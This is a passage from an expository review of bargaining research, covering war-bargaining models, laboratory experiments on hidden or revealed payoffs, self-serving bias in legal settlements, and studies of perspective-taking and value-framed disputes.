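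The difference arises because A's cost of war affects only A, while its strength affects what both sides can expect from fighting. When costs are secret, no government can expect more from war than its known chance of winning, and the two sides' chances add up to 1. But both sides can have good reason to hold expectations that add up to more than 1 if strength is secret.

Fey and Ramsay give a historical example of each case. In the 1930s, the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German arms but unsure how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria were sure that Israel would defend itself but did not know how well its army would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts. They could not settle the question by telling Israel about the plan, because that would have ruined the surprise.

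This suggests that opponents who want to avoid war may be in less danger from not knowing each other's values than from not knowing each other's strength. But that depends on someone choosing the right procedure, and in Fearon's model, A preferred to gamble.

### Whether two confident sides can both want a war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars tend to start when both sides expect to do well. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, and it resembles the duel. In a 2007 paper, Fey and Ramsay argued that mutual optimism cannot explain war between rational governments that start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned.

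The table of strong and weak armies illustrates the argument. Suppose each side holds half the territory, worth 0.5, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and war happens only if both sides choose it. A weak side never chooses war, because war is worth at most 0.4 to it. If A is strong, its choice matters only when B also chooses war, and only a strong B would. War against a strong B is worth 0.4 to A, less than the 0.5 it already has. A therefore keeps the peace, even though it would expect 0.55 from fighting an opponent of unknown strength. B keeps the peace for the same reason.

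The principle behind this comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly continue to disagree about a probability. An opponent's confidence is evidence, and a rational person takes it into account. On this view, each duellist should have wondered why the other was so keen.

Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that the argument relies on the assumption that either side can keep the peace by itself. Governments usually can't, because either one can start a war. If A can attack alone in the example, it doesn't need to consider what B's willingness to fight reveals. It compares 0.5 with 0.55 and attacks. Slantchev and Tarar concluded that mutual optimism can cause war in the standard bargaining models.

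Fey and Ramsay themselves assume in their 2011 paper that either side can start a war, and they describe its results as a complement to the earlier argument. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about which assumption fits the world, and Slantchev and Tarar's seems to fit most wars better. A country can sometimes avoid fighting by giving in, as Denmark did in 1940, but it does not keep its half of the territory. The 2007 argument fits cases in which both sides must consent, such as a duel.

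Both sides of this debate assume that the parties would agree if they could honestly share what they know. Real opponents may still disagree, since people often interpret the same facts in their own favour.

### Judging alike while seeing the matter differently

Even people who report the same beliefs and preferences may not have the same thing in mind. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2023), by the psychologist Kerem Oktar and his co-authors, distinguishes two ways in which people can differ. They may evaluate the same object differently, or represent it differently, for example by grouping it with different things. Researchers can measure differences in representation by asking each person how similar pairs of items are and comparing the answers.

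Suppose A and B both approve of an arrangement that lets B take half the river's water each summer. A thinks of it as lending a neighbour a tool, and B thinks of it as buying a field. A survey that asked only whether they approved would find complete agreement. If B then offers to sell its half to a bottling company, A will think B is selling something it borrowed, while B will think it is free to sell what it owns.

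Two people may also argue about whether a policy is fair when one means equal treatment and the other means equal results. Once they separate the two meanings, they might find that they agree about both. Until then, telling them more about the policy's effects would not help much.

This matters for the theorems because Harsanyi's assumes that everyone is choosing from the same list of outcomes, described in enough detail to include whatever anyone cares about. The result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* assumes less, since the two owners can divide up the possible states of the world differently, provided they agree on what the machine can observe and do. A and B could likewise write their contract in litres and dates, which both can check, and leave open whether the water is a loan or a purchase. That would work until the bottling company called and the difference between a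 loan and a purchase began to matter.

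## Laboratory bargaining in which payoffs are revealed or hidden

Fearon's model and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem both predict that bargainers will miss worthwhile deals when they don't know each other's payoffs. An experimenter can check this by giving two strangers something to divide, showing them each other's payoffs or hiding them, and counting the pairs that fail to agree. The strangers nearly always divide money or a chance of winning it, so these experiments can show the effect of learning how much money a deal would bring someone else, but not the effect of learning what that person holds sacred. Still, one moral value, the players' idea of a fair share, explains much of what they do.

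### Lottery tickets for unequal prizes

Early experimenters paid people in cash and assumed that every dollar was worth the same to everyone. According to the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*, game theorists found this unpersuasive, because in their theory all differences between people are differences in their utility functions. The economist Alvin Roth and his colleague Michael Malouf avoided this problem in a 1979 experiment, which they describe in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982).

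Each pair divided a set of lottery tickets. A player who got 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise won nothing. If the pair ran out of time, neither won anything. Since each player could only win or lose, we can score winning as 1 and losing as 0, so 40% of the tickets is worth 0.4 to that player, whatever their attitude to money or risk. The players therefore had complete information in the sense of bargaining theory, even if they didn't know the size of each other's prizes. Nash's rule doesn't depend on the scale of each person's utilities, so it predicts an equal split of the tickets in every case.

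The players sat at separate computer terminals and typed messages to opponents they could not identify. In 11 pairs both players knew both prizes, and in 8 pairs each knew only their own. They played four games against different opponents, and in two games player 2 could not take more than 60% of the tickets. The table shows player 1's average share minus player 2's, in percentage points.

| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Both knew both prizes | Each knew only their own |
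|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1, player 2 limited to 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75, player 2 limited to 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

A gap of 34.6 points means the tickets were split about 67% to 33%. A 75% to 25% split would have given both players the same amount on average, about 94 cents each. At 67% to 33%, the player with the smaller prize could expect about 84 cents and the other about $1.23. Pairs who didn't know each other's prizes divided the tickets almost evenly, so without either player knowing it, one could expect about three times as much money as the other.

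In an earlier experiment by Nydegger and Owen (1975), ten pairs of players who could see each other sat at a table and divided 60 poker chips. Each chip was worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each got 40 cents. Agreements between Roth and Malouf's anonymous pairs varied much more, and Roth and Malouf suggest anonymity as a possible reason.

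Learning the prizes gave these players a second idea of fairness. Equal tickets and equal money had seemed like the same thing, but now the player with the smaller prize had a reason to ask for more tickets. The players were not correcting a mistake about each other's utilities, because they already knew everything needed to apply Nash's rule.

This player may simply have been using the prizes as a bargaining tactic. Roth, Malouf and J. Keith Murnighan tested this in 1981 by stating the prizes in chips, which were worth a different amount of cash to each player. Some pairs knew how many chips were in each other's prize but not what the chips were worth. A player in such a pair could make any argument about chips that a player in the first experiment could make about dollars, such as "your prize is three times mine, so I should have more tickets." *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*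 (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that the argument failed. These pairs divided the tickets about evenly, as did pairs who knew nothing about the other's prize, while pairs who knew the cash values moved towards equal money. The researchers had expected the opposite. Learning about the other side's payoff seems to change an agreement when both sides accept it as a reason for changing the terms, and these players accepted dollars as a reason but not chips.

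### Who knew, and who knew that the other knew

In the 1979 experiment, either both players knew both prizes or neither did. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) gave one player a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and varied which of them knew both. They also varied whether this was common knowledge, meaning that both players knew who knew what, knew that the other knew this, and so on. In half the conditions, both players received the same instructions stating who would know the prizes. In the other half, players learned only that their opponent might or might not know their prize.

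The terms of the agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. That makes sense, because only the $5 player gained by pointing out that the prizes differed. The players would get equal money on average, $4 each, if the $5 player had 80% of the tickets. The percentages of pairs that failed to agree appear in *Nash Bargaining*.

| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
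|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Every failure to agree was a waste, since any division of the tickets would have given both players some chance of a prize. In both columns, the pairs in which neither player knew the other's prize failed least. If ignorance of payoffs were the main cause of failure, the pairs who both knew the prizes should have failed least. The gap between 14% and 17% could be chance, but the gap between 8% and 26% is less likely to be.

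Pairs failed to agree most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player was unsure whether the $5 player knew them. A possible explanation, which fits the results, is that the $20 player bluffed. Suppose the $5 player asks for 75% of the tickets because the prizes are so unequal. The $20 player can't check the other's prize, and may think it worth denying that his own is large. Only 19% of pairs failed when the $20 player knew that the other would recognize such a denial as false.

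Roth and Schoumaker conclude that pairs fail to agree more often without common knowledge, and a simple average of the four rows supports this (21% against 17.5%). But the whole difference comes from the two rows in which the $5 player knew both prizes. In the other two, pairs without common knowledge failed slightly less often.

Players' expectations of each other may also affect which agreement they reach. Roth and Schoumaker tested this with prizes of $40 and $10 that both players knew. Each player played 25 games and believed that all of them were against people, but the first 15 were against a computer. In one group, the computer insisted on at least 75% against $40 players and accepted 20% against $10 players. In another, both kinds of player learned to expect about half. The players then faced members of their own group and could see how each opponent had fared in the last few computer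 games. Players who had learned to expect different shares went on to get different shares, although the prizes and rules were the same. So people who know each other's payoffs may still need a shared expectation of what each will accept.

### Eight options and two minutes

Lottery tickets are a poor test of whether knowledge helps people find better deals, because once a pair has divided all the tickets, one player can gain only if the other loses. Schroeter and Vyrastekova (2003), in *Does it take Three to Make Two Happy?*, used a task in which some deals were plainly better than others. They wanted to isolate one function of mediators, giving each side trustworthy information about what a settlement would mean for the other.

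At Tilburg University, 156 students played ten rounds each, with a new partner every time. Each pair had two minutes to agree by computer on one of eight options. Each option was worth between 1 and 10 points to each player, and 10 points were worth €5. If they did not agree, both got nothing. Neither could pay the other to accept an option, because the researchers had in mind conflicts about things like pride and hurt feelings, which people can't easily settle with money.

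In some sessions, the players saw both sets of points. In others, they saw only their own, and could attach an unchecked message to each offer saying how many points the offer would give the sender. In a third set, they saw only their own points at first, but could ask to exchange information. If both asked, the computer showed each of them all the true payoffs.

| Result | Both saw all payoffs (210 rounds) | Each saw only their own (200) | Could exchange, and did (149) | Could exchange, but did not (221) |
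|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total of points | 65% | 69% | 58% | 66% |
| Equal points | 13% | 6% | 28% | 5% |
| One player's favourite option | 7% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| Other agreement | 6% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| No agreement | 10% | 11% | 7% | 10% |

Full information made almost no difference to how often pairs failed to agree. They failed in 20 of 210 rounds when they saw all the payoffs and in 21 of 200 when they saw only their own. The reasons for failure did differ. When players saw only their own payoffs, 19 of the 42 players in failed rounds were still holding out for their favourite option, unable to see that it usually gave the other player very little. When players saw everything, only 7 of 40 did this. Just over half were proposing an option with the highest possible total but disagreed about which of those options to take, a dispute that was more common with full information.

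Full information also slowed people down. Of the pairs who had it, 60% agreed only in the last 30 seconds, compared with 39% of pairs who saw only their own points. The difference in average bargaining time was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.067). The delay harmed nobody in the laboratory, because everyone knew exactly when the two minutes would end. A strike or a siege has no known deadline, and each day of delay does harm.

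Part of the delay came from arguments about what was fair. In one round, the options included 9 points for one player and 6 for the other, the reverse, and 6 each. A player who would get 6 either way loses nothing by insisting on equality, while a player who would get 9 can say that it is silly to throw away 3 points. This is self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret shared facts or standards of fairness in one's own favour. When every highest-total option gave both players more than the equal one, 92% of fully informed pairs chose a highest-total option, compared with 83% of pairs in which each player saw only their own points. When the highest-total options gave extra points to only one player, the figures were 56% and 65%. Knowing both players' payoffs therefore made pairs more likely to choose the larger total when both gained from it, but less likely when only one did.

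Some players in the second situation may have wanted the 9 for themselves. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since having several highest-total options to disagree over, rather than just one, made no statistically clear difference.

The messages confirm Fearon's pessimism about asking people what they would accept. In the sessions with private information, only about 16% of the 2,031 messages were true, and 72% understated what the offer was worth to the sender, because players wanted to appear to be making a sacrifice.

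### When people choose to share

Pairs who exchanged information voluntarily failed to agree in 10 of 149 rounds, the lowest failure rate in the experiment. They also agreed on equal points more than twice as often as pairs who saw all the payoffs from the start. Schroeter and Vyrastekova conclude that the way people obtain information matters more than the information itself.

Players might be more likely to agree when they choose to exchange payoff information than when the experimenter reveals it. A player who asks for an exchange offers to reveal their own payoffs as well as to learn the other's, and would lose the chance to understate what they stand to gain. Asking is therefore a sign that a player would rather find a deal than win by bluffing, and once each has seen the other ask, both have some reason to behave better. When the experimenter shows everyone all the payoffs, neither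 player learns whether the other would have been willing to share.

The figures for honesty fit this a little. When an exchange was possible, 25% of the messages that stated a value were true, compared with 18% when it was not. Players also chose to say nothing in 51% of messages rather than about 8%, presumably because the exchange could expose a lie. Some of this silence may come from the software, which left silence as the only option once a pair had exchanged information.

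However, the comparison between pairs who shared information and pairs who saw everything from the start isn't randomised. Players whom the experimenters allowed to share chose whether to do so, and those who want to share may be easier to deal with anyway. Timing also distorts the comparison, because a pair that settled in the first few seconds had no need to share and so counts as not having shared.

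Comparing whole treatments is safer. Of the 370 rounds in which players could exchange information, 32 (8.6%) failed, compared with 9.5% under full information and 10.5% under private information. These differences are small. Pairs who exchanged information were also not significantly faster than fully informed pairs. They were faster if we count only those who exchanged it within the first minute, but that selects the keenest players.

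Schroeter and Vyrastekova tested whether a particular sort of person asks to share. After the bargaining, each student decided ten times how to divide points with a stranger who had no say. About half the students followed one of three patterns. Some took the most for themselves, some chose the highest combined total, and some chose the highest combined total only if they came out ahead of the other person. These groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for an exchange. This is weak evidence against the idea that sharers are simply nicer people, because the other half of the students fitted none of the patterns.

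An experimenter could separate the explanations better by tossing a coin to decide which mutual requests to grant. The pairs who were refused would still know that both had asked. If they did as well as the others, goodwill would explain the result. Until someone runs this experiment, the result gives only modest support to mediators who argue that courts lose something when they force people into mediation.

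### Small gains and large gains

Full information may have made so little difference overall because it helps in some disputes and hurts in others. Bochet and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment at the University of Valencia. A buyer and a seller could trade up to three items. The computer drew each item's value to the buyer and its cost to the seller at random between 0 and 33, so about half the items were worth trading. After the first minute, the talks had a 4% chance of collapsing in each ten-second interval.

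In some pairs, each person knew only their own values or costs. In others, each also knew the total the pair could gain together, but not which items it would come from. In a third group, both people knew everything. Within each group, some pairs could make offers for bundles of items, while others had to price every item separately. Figures from a 2021 draft by Bochet and colleagues show how often pairs traded an item when the gain from trading it was 8 points or less.

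| What the pair knew | Worthwhile small-gain items traded |
|---|---|
| Only their own values or costs | 57% |
| The total gain as well, with separate prices only | 54% |
| The total gain as well, with bundles allowed | 72% |
| Everything | 81% |

Knowledge clearly helped here, as theory predicts for deals that offer only a small gain. The theoretically best procedure for people with private information would trade none of these items, so even the pairs who knew least did better by trading some. The 72% also supports the theorem that knowing the total gain is enough if people can bargain over bundles, since the difference between 72% and 81% was not statistically significant.

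But knowing the total did not help pairs who had to price each item separately. When two or three items were worth trading, these pairs were less likely to trade those with small gains than were pairs who knew only their own values or costs. They knew there was a gain to share but not which items it came from, and may have held out for a share of it on every item.

Full information stopped being an advantage when the available gain was large. In the draft, pairs who knew only their own values or costs achieved about half of the available gain when it was small, and nearly all of it when it was large. Pairs who knew the total gain, or had full information, achieved between 75% and 80% whatever its size. The two groups did equally well when the total was about 25 points. Overall, the two effects cancelled out, and pairs in every treatment achieved between 75% and 82% of the available gain,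 with no significant differences between treatments.

For example, suppose an item is worth 30 points to the buyer and costs the seller 5. At a price of 22, the buyer gains 8 and the seller gains 17. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's cost knows only about their own gain of 8, and may well accept. A buyer who does know the cost can see that the seller gains more than twice as much, and may insist on a price of 17.5, which gives each of them 12.5. If the seller refuses, they could fail to agree and lose all 25 points. They would have less to disagree about if the total gain were only 4.

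The bargaining records support this explanation. When players knew everything, more than 15% of their offers repeated their previous demand, compared with less than 5% when they knew only their own values or costs. The researchers also measured how much risk each player would take in a lottery, and how much each tried to keep when proposing a division of €5. When players knew the total, those who took more risk in the lottery were less likely to reach an agreement. Players who had tried to keep more than half of the €5 were also less likely to agree, though this effect was clear only under full information. Neither trait made much difference when the total was unknown. Bochet and colleagues describe the result as brinkmanship, in which people delay an agreement they want, hoping the other will give in first.

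Players who knew little often reached agreement by taking turns and making each new offer halfway between their own last offer and the other player's. If the buyer had offered 10 and the seller asked for 20, the buyer then offered 15. Players can do this without knowing each other's values. Other researchers have found the same habit among people who haggle on eBay.

Experiments with ultimatum games have had similar results. In these games, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Schroeter and Vyrastekova cite several studies in which responders accepted more offers, and more unequal ones, when they did not know how much the proposer would get. Bochet and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2020) likewise found that fairness matters more in ultimatum games when people have complete information.

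These extra agreements do not make ignorance a good basis for peace. A responder who accepts €2 without knowing that the proposer keeps €8 gets more than the fallback, but might be furious to learn the terms. In the laboratory the two never meet again, but a similar agreement between neighbours could break down if the one who got less found out.

### The same file, read from two sides

The players in these experiments argued about which rule was fair, but they agreed on the numbers. Real opponents are more likely to share witness statements, accounts and old letters, which each side can interpret differently.

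In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people identical papers from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and delay cost them both money. If they failed to agree, the judge's decision would apply. Before the talks, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, and earned a bonus for a close guess.

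Everyone had the same facts and the same stakes, and the two groups differed only in whether people learned which side they were on before or after reading the papers. Among those who learned their side first, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among those who learned it afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

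This comparison is randomised, so it is much stronger evidence than the results on voluntary sharing. It also shows that the bias is at least partly sincere, because people had nothing to gain by exaggerating in a private guess and gave up a likely bonus when their guess was too far off. An honest exchange of all the evidence would therefore not have given these pairs the same beliefs, because each side had already decided what the evidence meant.

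People are less biased if they judge the facts before learning which side they are on, but real litigants know their side from the start. In a later experiment with the same case, *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked people who already knew their side to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who made no such list. It seems that some of the bias can be undone, at least when the negotiators weren't involved in the accident themselves.

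In *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, Loewenstein and Moore (2004) report a bargaining experiment that varied whether the shared information was open to more than one interpretation. Most theories of legal discovery, the stage at which each side has to show the other its evidence, assume that sharing information brings expectations together and makes a settlement easier. In the experiment, sharing information that had only one obvious interpretation did bring the two sides' expectations together, and they settled sooner. When people could interpret the information in several ways, sharing it drove their expectations apart and delayed the settlement.

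This gives a way to predict when disclosure will help. A bank statement that shows whether a firm can afford a pay rise ought to bring a union and a company closer to agreement. A file of complaints about how managers have treated their staff may push them further apart, because each side will see it as proof of what it already believed.

### Used cars

Most of these players were students bargaining for small sums, and professionals might do better. Bochet and colleagues compare their results with those of Larsen's (2021) study of the wholesale used-car trade, *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*. In this market, a buyer and a seller may bargain after an auction fails to produce a sale, and Larsen uses the bids to estimate limits on what the car was worth to each of them.

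He estimates that hidden values should reduce this market's efficiency very little, because the best procedure that works with private information would achieve nearly as much as one with full information. Actual bargaining falls short of full efficiency by between 12% and 23%. Bochet and colleagues, whose fully informed players lost a similar share, take this as a sign that the same habits, such as holding out too long or arguing over who gets the larger part, contribute to both losses.

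That may be right, but Larsen never observed what happens when dealers learn each other's values. He inferred the values from bids and attributed the bargaining's shortfall to other causes, which could include trade habits unrelated to fairness. His data do make it less likely that people miss deals in the laboratory only because they are inexperienced and the money is too small to matter. Dealers bargain over cars for a living, and they still walk away from sales that would have benefited both sides.

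## Experiments on taking the other side's perspective and on moral stakes

In the bargaining experiments described so far, the experimenter decided how much people knew about each other's payoffs. In most negotiations, people have to guess what the other side wants, then improve the guess by thinking or talking. Psychologists have found that the first guess is often wrong and that the mistake costs both sides money. It is less clear that trying to see a dispute from the opponent's perspective corrects the mistake. Even a correct guess may help little in a dispute about right and wrong, because people may refuse on principle to make the trades it reveals.

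### The assumption of mirrored priorities

Suppose A cares more about land than about water and knows nothing about B's priorities. A will probably assume that B also cares more about land, and that anything B gains must come at A's expense. Pietroni et al. (2008) call this "fixed-pie perception" and count it among the main reasons negotiators miss trades across issues.

In *Social perception in negotiation* (1990), Thompson and Hastie found that most negotiators began by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learned during the talks that both sides could gain, mostly within the first few minutes. Negotiators who understood the other side's interests early earned more than those who took longer. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), they analysed what negotiators said while thinking aloud and concluded that starting with a false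 belief need not do harm if the negotiator drops it early.

In the job negotiation that Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) used in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, both sides can do better by conceding the issue they care less about than by splitting each issue evenly. The candidate's bonus is worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, while the length of the vacation is worth up to 1,600 to the candidate and 4,000 to the recruiter. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 2,800 points. If the candidate gets the full bonus and the recruiter gets the short vacation, each gets 4,000.

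Some negotiators don't notice when both sides want the same thing. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) gives the hypothetical example of an employee who wants more training but assumes that management won't want to provide it, although management wants better-trained staff. In one of Thompson's simulations, the parties had identical preferences on two of the eight issues, yet 39% of pairs failed to choose the option they both preferred on at least one of them. Those who did choose it often thought they had beaten the other side. Thompson and Hastie found that this error was unrelated to the error about priorities, so correcting one may not correct the other. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that agreements that fail to use shared interests were common.

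A frank opponent is easier both to understand and to reach a good deal with, which could explain the link between understanding and profit. Two sets of experiments address this by changing what negotiators believe. In *Unfixing the fixed pie*, De Dreu, Koole and Steinel (2000) held some negotiators accountable for how they negotiated. These negotiators were less likely to keep the false assumption and reached more agreements that exploited differences in priorities. Pietroni et al. had people bargain over two issues with a simulated opponent that showed emotions. When it reacted happily on the issue that mattered most to the participant and angrily on the other, participants more often realised that the priorities differed and more often tried to trade. The reverse pattern strengthened the false assumption.

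In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers noticed compatible interests more often than the negotiators did. Greater involvement made partisan observers less accurate but neutral observers more accurate. This is some evidence in favour of using mediators, who may see a deal that neither party can.

Bazerman also blames the fixed-pie assumption for the way people discount an opponent's proposals. In 1990, Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge a proposal for arms reduction. Of those who thought it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% said it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union and 16% said it favoured the United States. Of those who thought it came from President Reagan, 27% said it favoured the Soviet Union and 27% the United States. It is reasonable to consider who proposed a treaty, since Gorbachev was unlikely to propose one that was bad for his own country.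 But a treaty that is good for the Soviet Union is bad for the United States only if the two countries' interests are opposed. People who assume they are opposed may like an arrangement less once they learn their opponent wants it.

### Working out what an opponent thinks, or feeling what they feel

Galinsky and colleagues compared perspective-taking with empathy in three studies of American MBA students. In the first two, one student played the owner of a gas station and another played a buyer. The most the buyer could pay was less than the least the owner could accept, so they could not reach a deal on price alone. But the owner needed money for a sailing trip and a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. If they learned about each other's plans, they could agree on a lower price and a promise of work.

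In the second study, the researchers told some buyers to work out the owner's thoughts, interests and purposes, others to imagine the owner's feelings, and a third group to concentrate only on their own role.

| What the buyer concentrated on | Pairs that reached a deal | Owner's satisfaction with how the buyer treated them (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Own role | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5.0 |
| The owner's feelings | 15 of 28 (54%) | 6.3 |
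| The owner's thoughts and interests | 19 of 25 (76%) | 5.7 |

Perspective-taking worked clearly better than concentrating on one's own role, but its advantage over empathy could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Owners were happiest with buyers who had imagined their feelings, and the researchers suggest that this goodwill might help in later negotiations or angrier disputes.

The comparison between the instructions is not quite fair, because only the perspective-takers read the words "interests and purposes", and the solution depended on the owner's purposes. The first study avoids this problem because it gave no such instructions and used a questionnaire to measure how much people usually take others' perspectives. Buyers who scored higher were more likely to get a deal, but they filled in the questionnaire a week after negotiating, so their success might have affected their answers.

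The third study used the job negotiation, in which a pair could earn at most 13,200 points. This time, only the recruiters received the instructions, which didn't mention interests.

| What the recruiter concentrated on | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total | Pairs that reached the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| The candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
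| The candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

Perspective-taking closed about half the gap between what the first group earned and the maximum, and both players benefited. The total was again not significantly higher than with empathy, and the main difference was in who got the extra points. Candidates facing an empathetic recruiter gained about 1,200 points, while the recruiters gained nothing. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, suggests why. Caring about the other side's outcome raised joint gains when people were also reluctant to give way, but not when they gave way easily. An empathetic recruiter who concedes the bonus without asking for a shorter vacation pleases the candidate but misses the chance to trade one for the other.

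All three studies tested whether people could find a good agreement that the researchers had hidden in the task. Thinking harder about what the other side wants could have a different effect if no such agreement exists, or if there is only a fixed amount to divide.

### When considering others makes people take more

Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, found that people who considered the others in their group thought it fair to take less for themselves, but then took more. In one experiment, groups competed in a cookie-baking contest and had to share a limited supply of good chocolate chips. According to the Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, some people wrote down only what would be fair for themselves, while others first considered what would be fair for everyone else. Those who first considered everyone else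 named a smaller fair share for themselves but took more chips.

In *Be Mindwise*, Epley describes another experiment, based on overfishing in the North Atlantic. Four people representing different fishing groups knew how many fish had to stay in the sea to sustain the stock. They discussed a fair solution for 25 minutes, and then each decided how much to catch. Some participants first considered what each of the others would think was fair. These participants trusted the others less and caught more, and their fish stocks collapsed fastest.

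The proposed mechanism is that people who think about their rivals' point of view expect selfishness from them, and act before the rivals can. Suppose the four groups can safely catch 100 tonnes between them, a fair share of 25 each. If one group expects the others to catch 35 tonnes each, it expects the stock to collapse even if it catches nothing itself, so it sees no gain in holding back. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, attribute these expectations to "cynical theories" about other people, which are most likely to come to mind when people are competing. The theories seem too cynical, because people in the 2006 experiments who had taken an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish that opponent would be.

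Thinking accurately about other people can also cause problems. Caruso and colleagues asked group members to consider how much work each of the others had done. This made people exaggerate their own part less, but those who had done most of the work became less satisfied, because they noticed how little the others had contributed.

Jason Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied whether the effect of perspective-taking depends on the relationship. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, 70 MBA students remembered either someone they had competed with or someone they had worked with, then imagined negotiating with that person. Some thought about their own approach, and others about the tactics the other person would use. Thinking about the other person's tactics made students who remembered a competitor more willing to use ethically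 questionable tactics themselves, but had no such effect on those who remembered a colleague. In *From Glue to Gasoline*, Pierce and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking amplifies whatever relationship already exists.

In another experiment, 233 students did the same exercise and then had four minutes to solve four anagrams, two of which had no solution. Anyone who reported solving more than two was lying. Perspective-takers exaggerated more if they had been thinking about a competitor. Thinking about a rival's tricks may put people in a mood to cheat. That explanation fits the result better than Pierce and colleagues' view that such dishonesty is a defence against being exploited, because lying about an anagram can't protect anyone from a former rival who isn't in the room.

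These findings contradict Galinsky's less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. The gas station buyers thought about what the owner needed, while Pierce's students thought about what an opponent might do to them. The buyers also risked nothing by misjudging the owner, since both had to sign any deal. In the fishing experiment, each person decided alone after the discussion, and nothing bound the others to what they had said, so expecting selfishness was much more dangerous. All four wanted plenty of fish, so nobody seems to have misunderstood the others' interests, and they needed an enforceable quota more than a better understanding of each other.

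### Imagining an opponent's mind and asking about it

Perspective-taking could help Galinsky's negotiators without making them better at judging what others think and feel. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments on whether telling people to put themselves in another person's place helps them understand that person more accurately. The tasks included recognising emotions in faces, telling real smiles from fake ones, detecting lies and predicting a partner's preferences. About two thirds of the people they surveyed beforehand expected perspective-taking to help. Perspective-taking made people less egocentric, but it did not consistently improve their accuracy and overall reduced it slightly.

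Epley describes an experiment in which 104 couples predicted each other's answers to twenty questions, such as whether the family was too heavily in debt. People who simply guessed were off by an average of 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. People who first wrote about a typical day in their partner's life and tried to imagine being them were off by 1.7 points. A third group talked through the questions with their partner before predicting the answers, and their error was little more than half that of the people who simply guessed. The couples had almost no idea how much talking helped, since all three groups were about equally confident.

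This casts doubt on Galinsky's explanation that perspective-takers understood their opponents better. The Glass Hammer's *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* reports a follow-up in which Galinsky and three colleagues concluded that perspective-taking works best when success depends on reading an opponent's intentions accurately. But Eyal and colleagues object that in the one experiment that measured accuracy, the opponents were hypothetical and the correct answers were the researchers' own judgements. They suggest that perspective-taking may help negotiators in another way, such as by making them more willing to cooperate. It may also lead them to ask more questions. Galinsky's pairs had 30 to 50 minutes to talk, so a buyer could ask why the owner was selling.

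Couples have little reason to mislead each other about how they like to pay for things, but opponents often do, as Schroeter and Vyrastekova's bargainers did. Bazerman recommends a way to learn the other side's priorities that depends less on honesty. A negotiator makes three offers at once, all equally good for themselves, and watches how the other side reacts. For example, a job candidate might offer a recruiter a choice between a larger bonus with less vacation and a smaller bonus with more vacation. The recruiter could pretend to prefer the second offer, but might then have to accept it. The candidate learns something either way, without having to imagine being a recruiter.

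### The same dispute as a conflict of interests or of values

The negotiators in these experiments were dividing bonuses, fish and chocolate. *Between a rock and a hard place* (Illes, 2021), a doctoral thesis from Leiden University, reviews what happens when people think the dispute is about right and wrong. An employer may be able to settle with an overworked employee by paying more, but offering a Muslim employee a higher salary to stop wearing her hijab at work may cause outrage.

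Disputes about values usually differ from disputes about money in many other ways, so psychologists have tried to change only how a dispute is framed. Kouzakova and colleagues (2012) gave people the same disagreement but presented it to some as a clash of values and to others as a clash over resources. People who thought it was about values felt that more of themselves was at stake and saw less common ground with the other side. Their heart and blood-vessel responses resembled those of people under threat, while the other group's resembled those of people facing a challenge they could meet.

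Framing also affected how people bargained. As Illes reports, Harinck and De Dreu (2004) found that people negotiating about values made fewer trades across issues and were less willing to give in than people negotiating about resources. In other experiments, people negotiating about values were less willing to compromise, did less to solve the problem together, and had lower joint outcomes.

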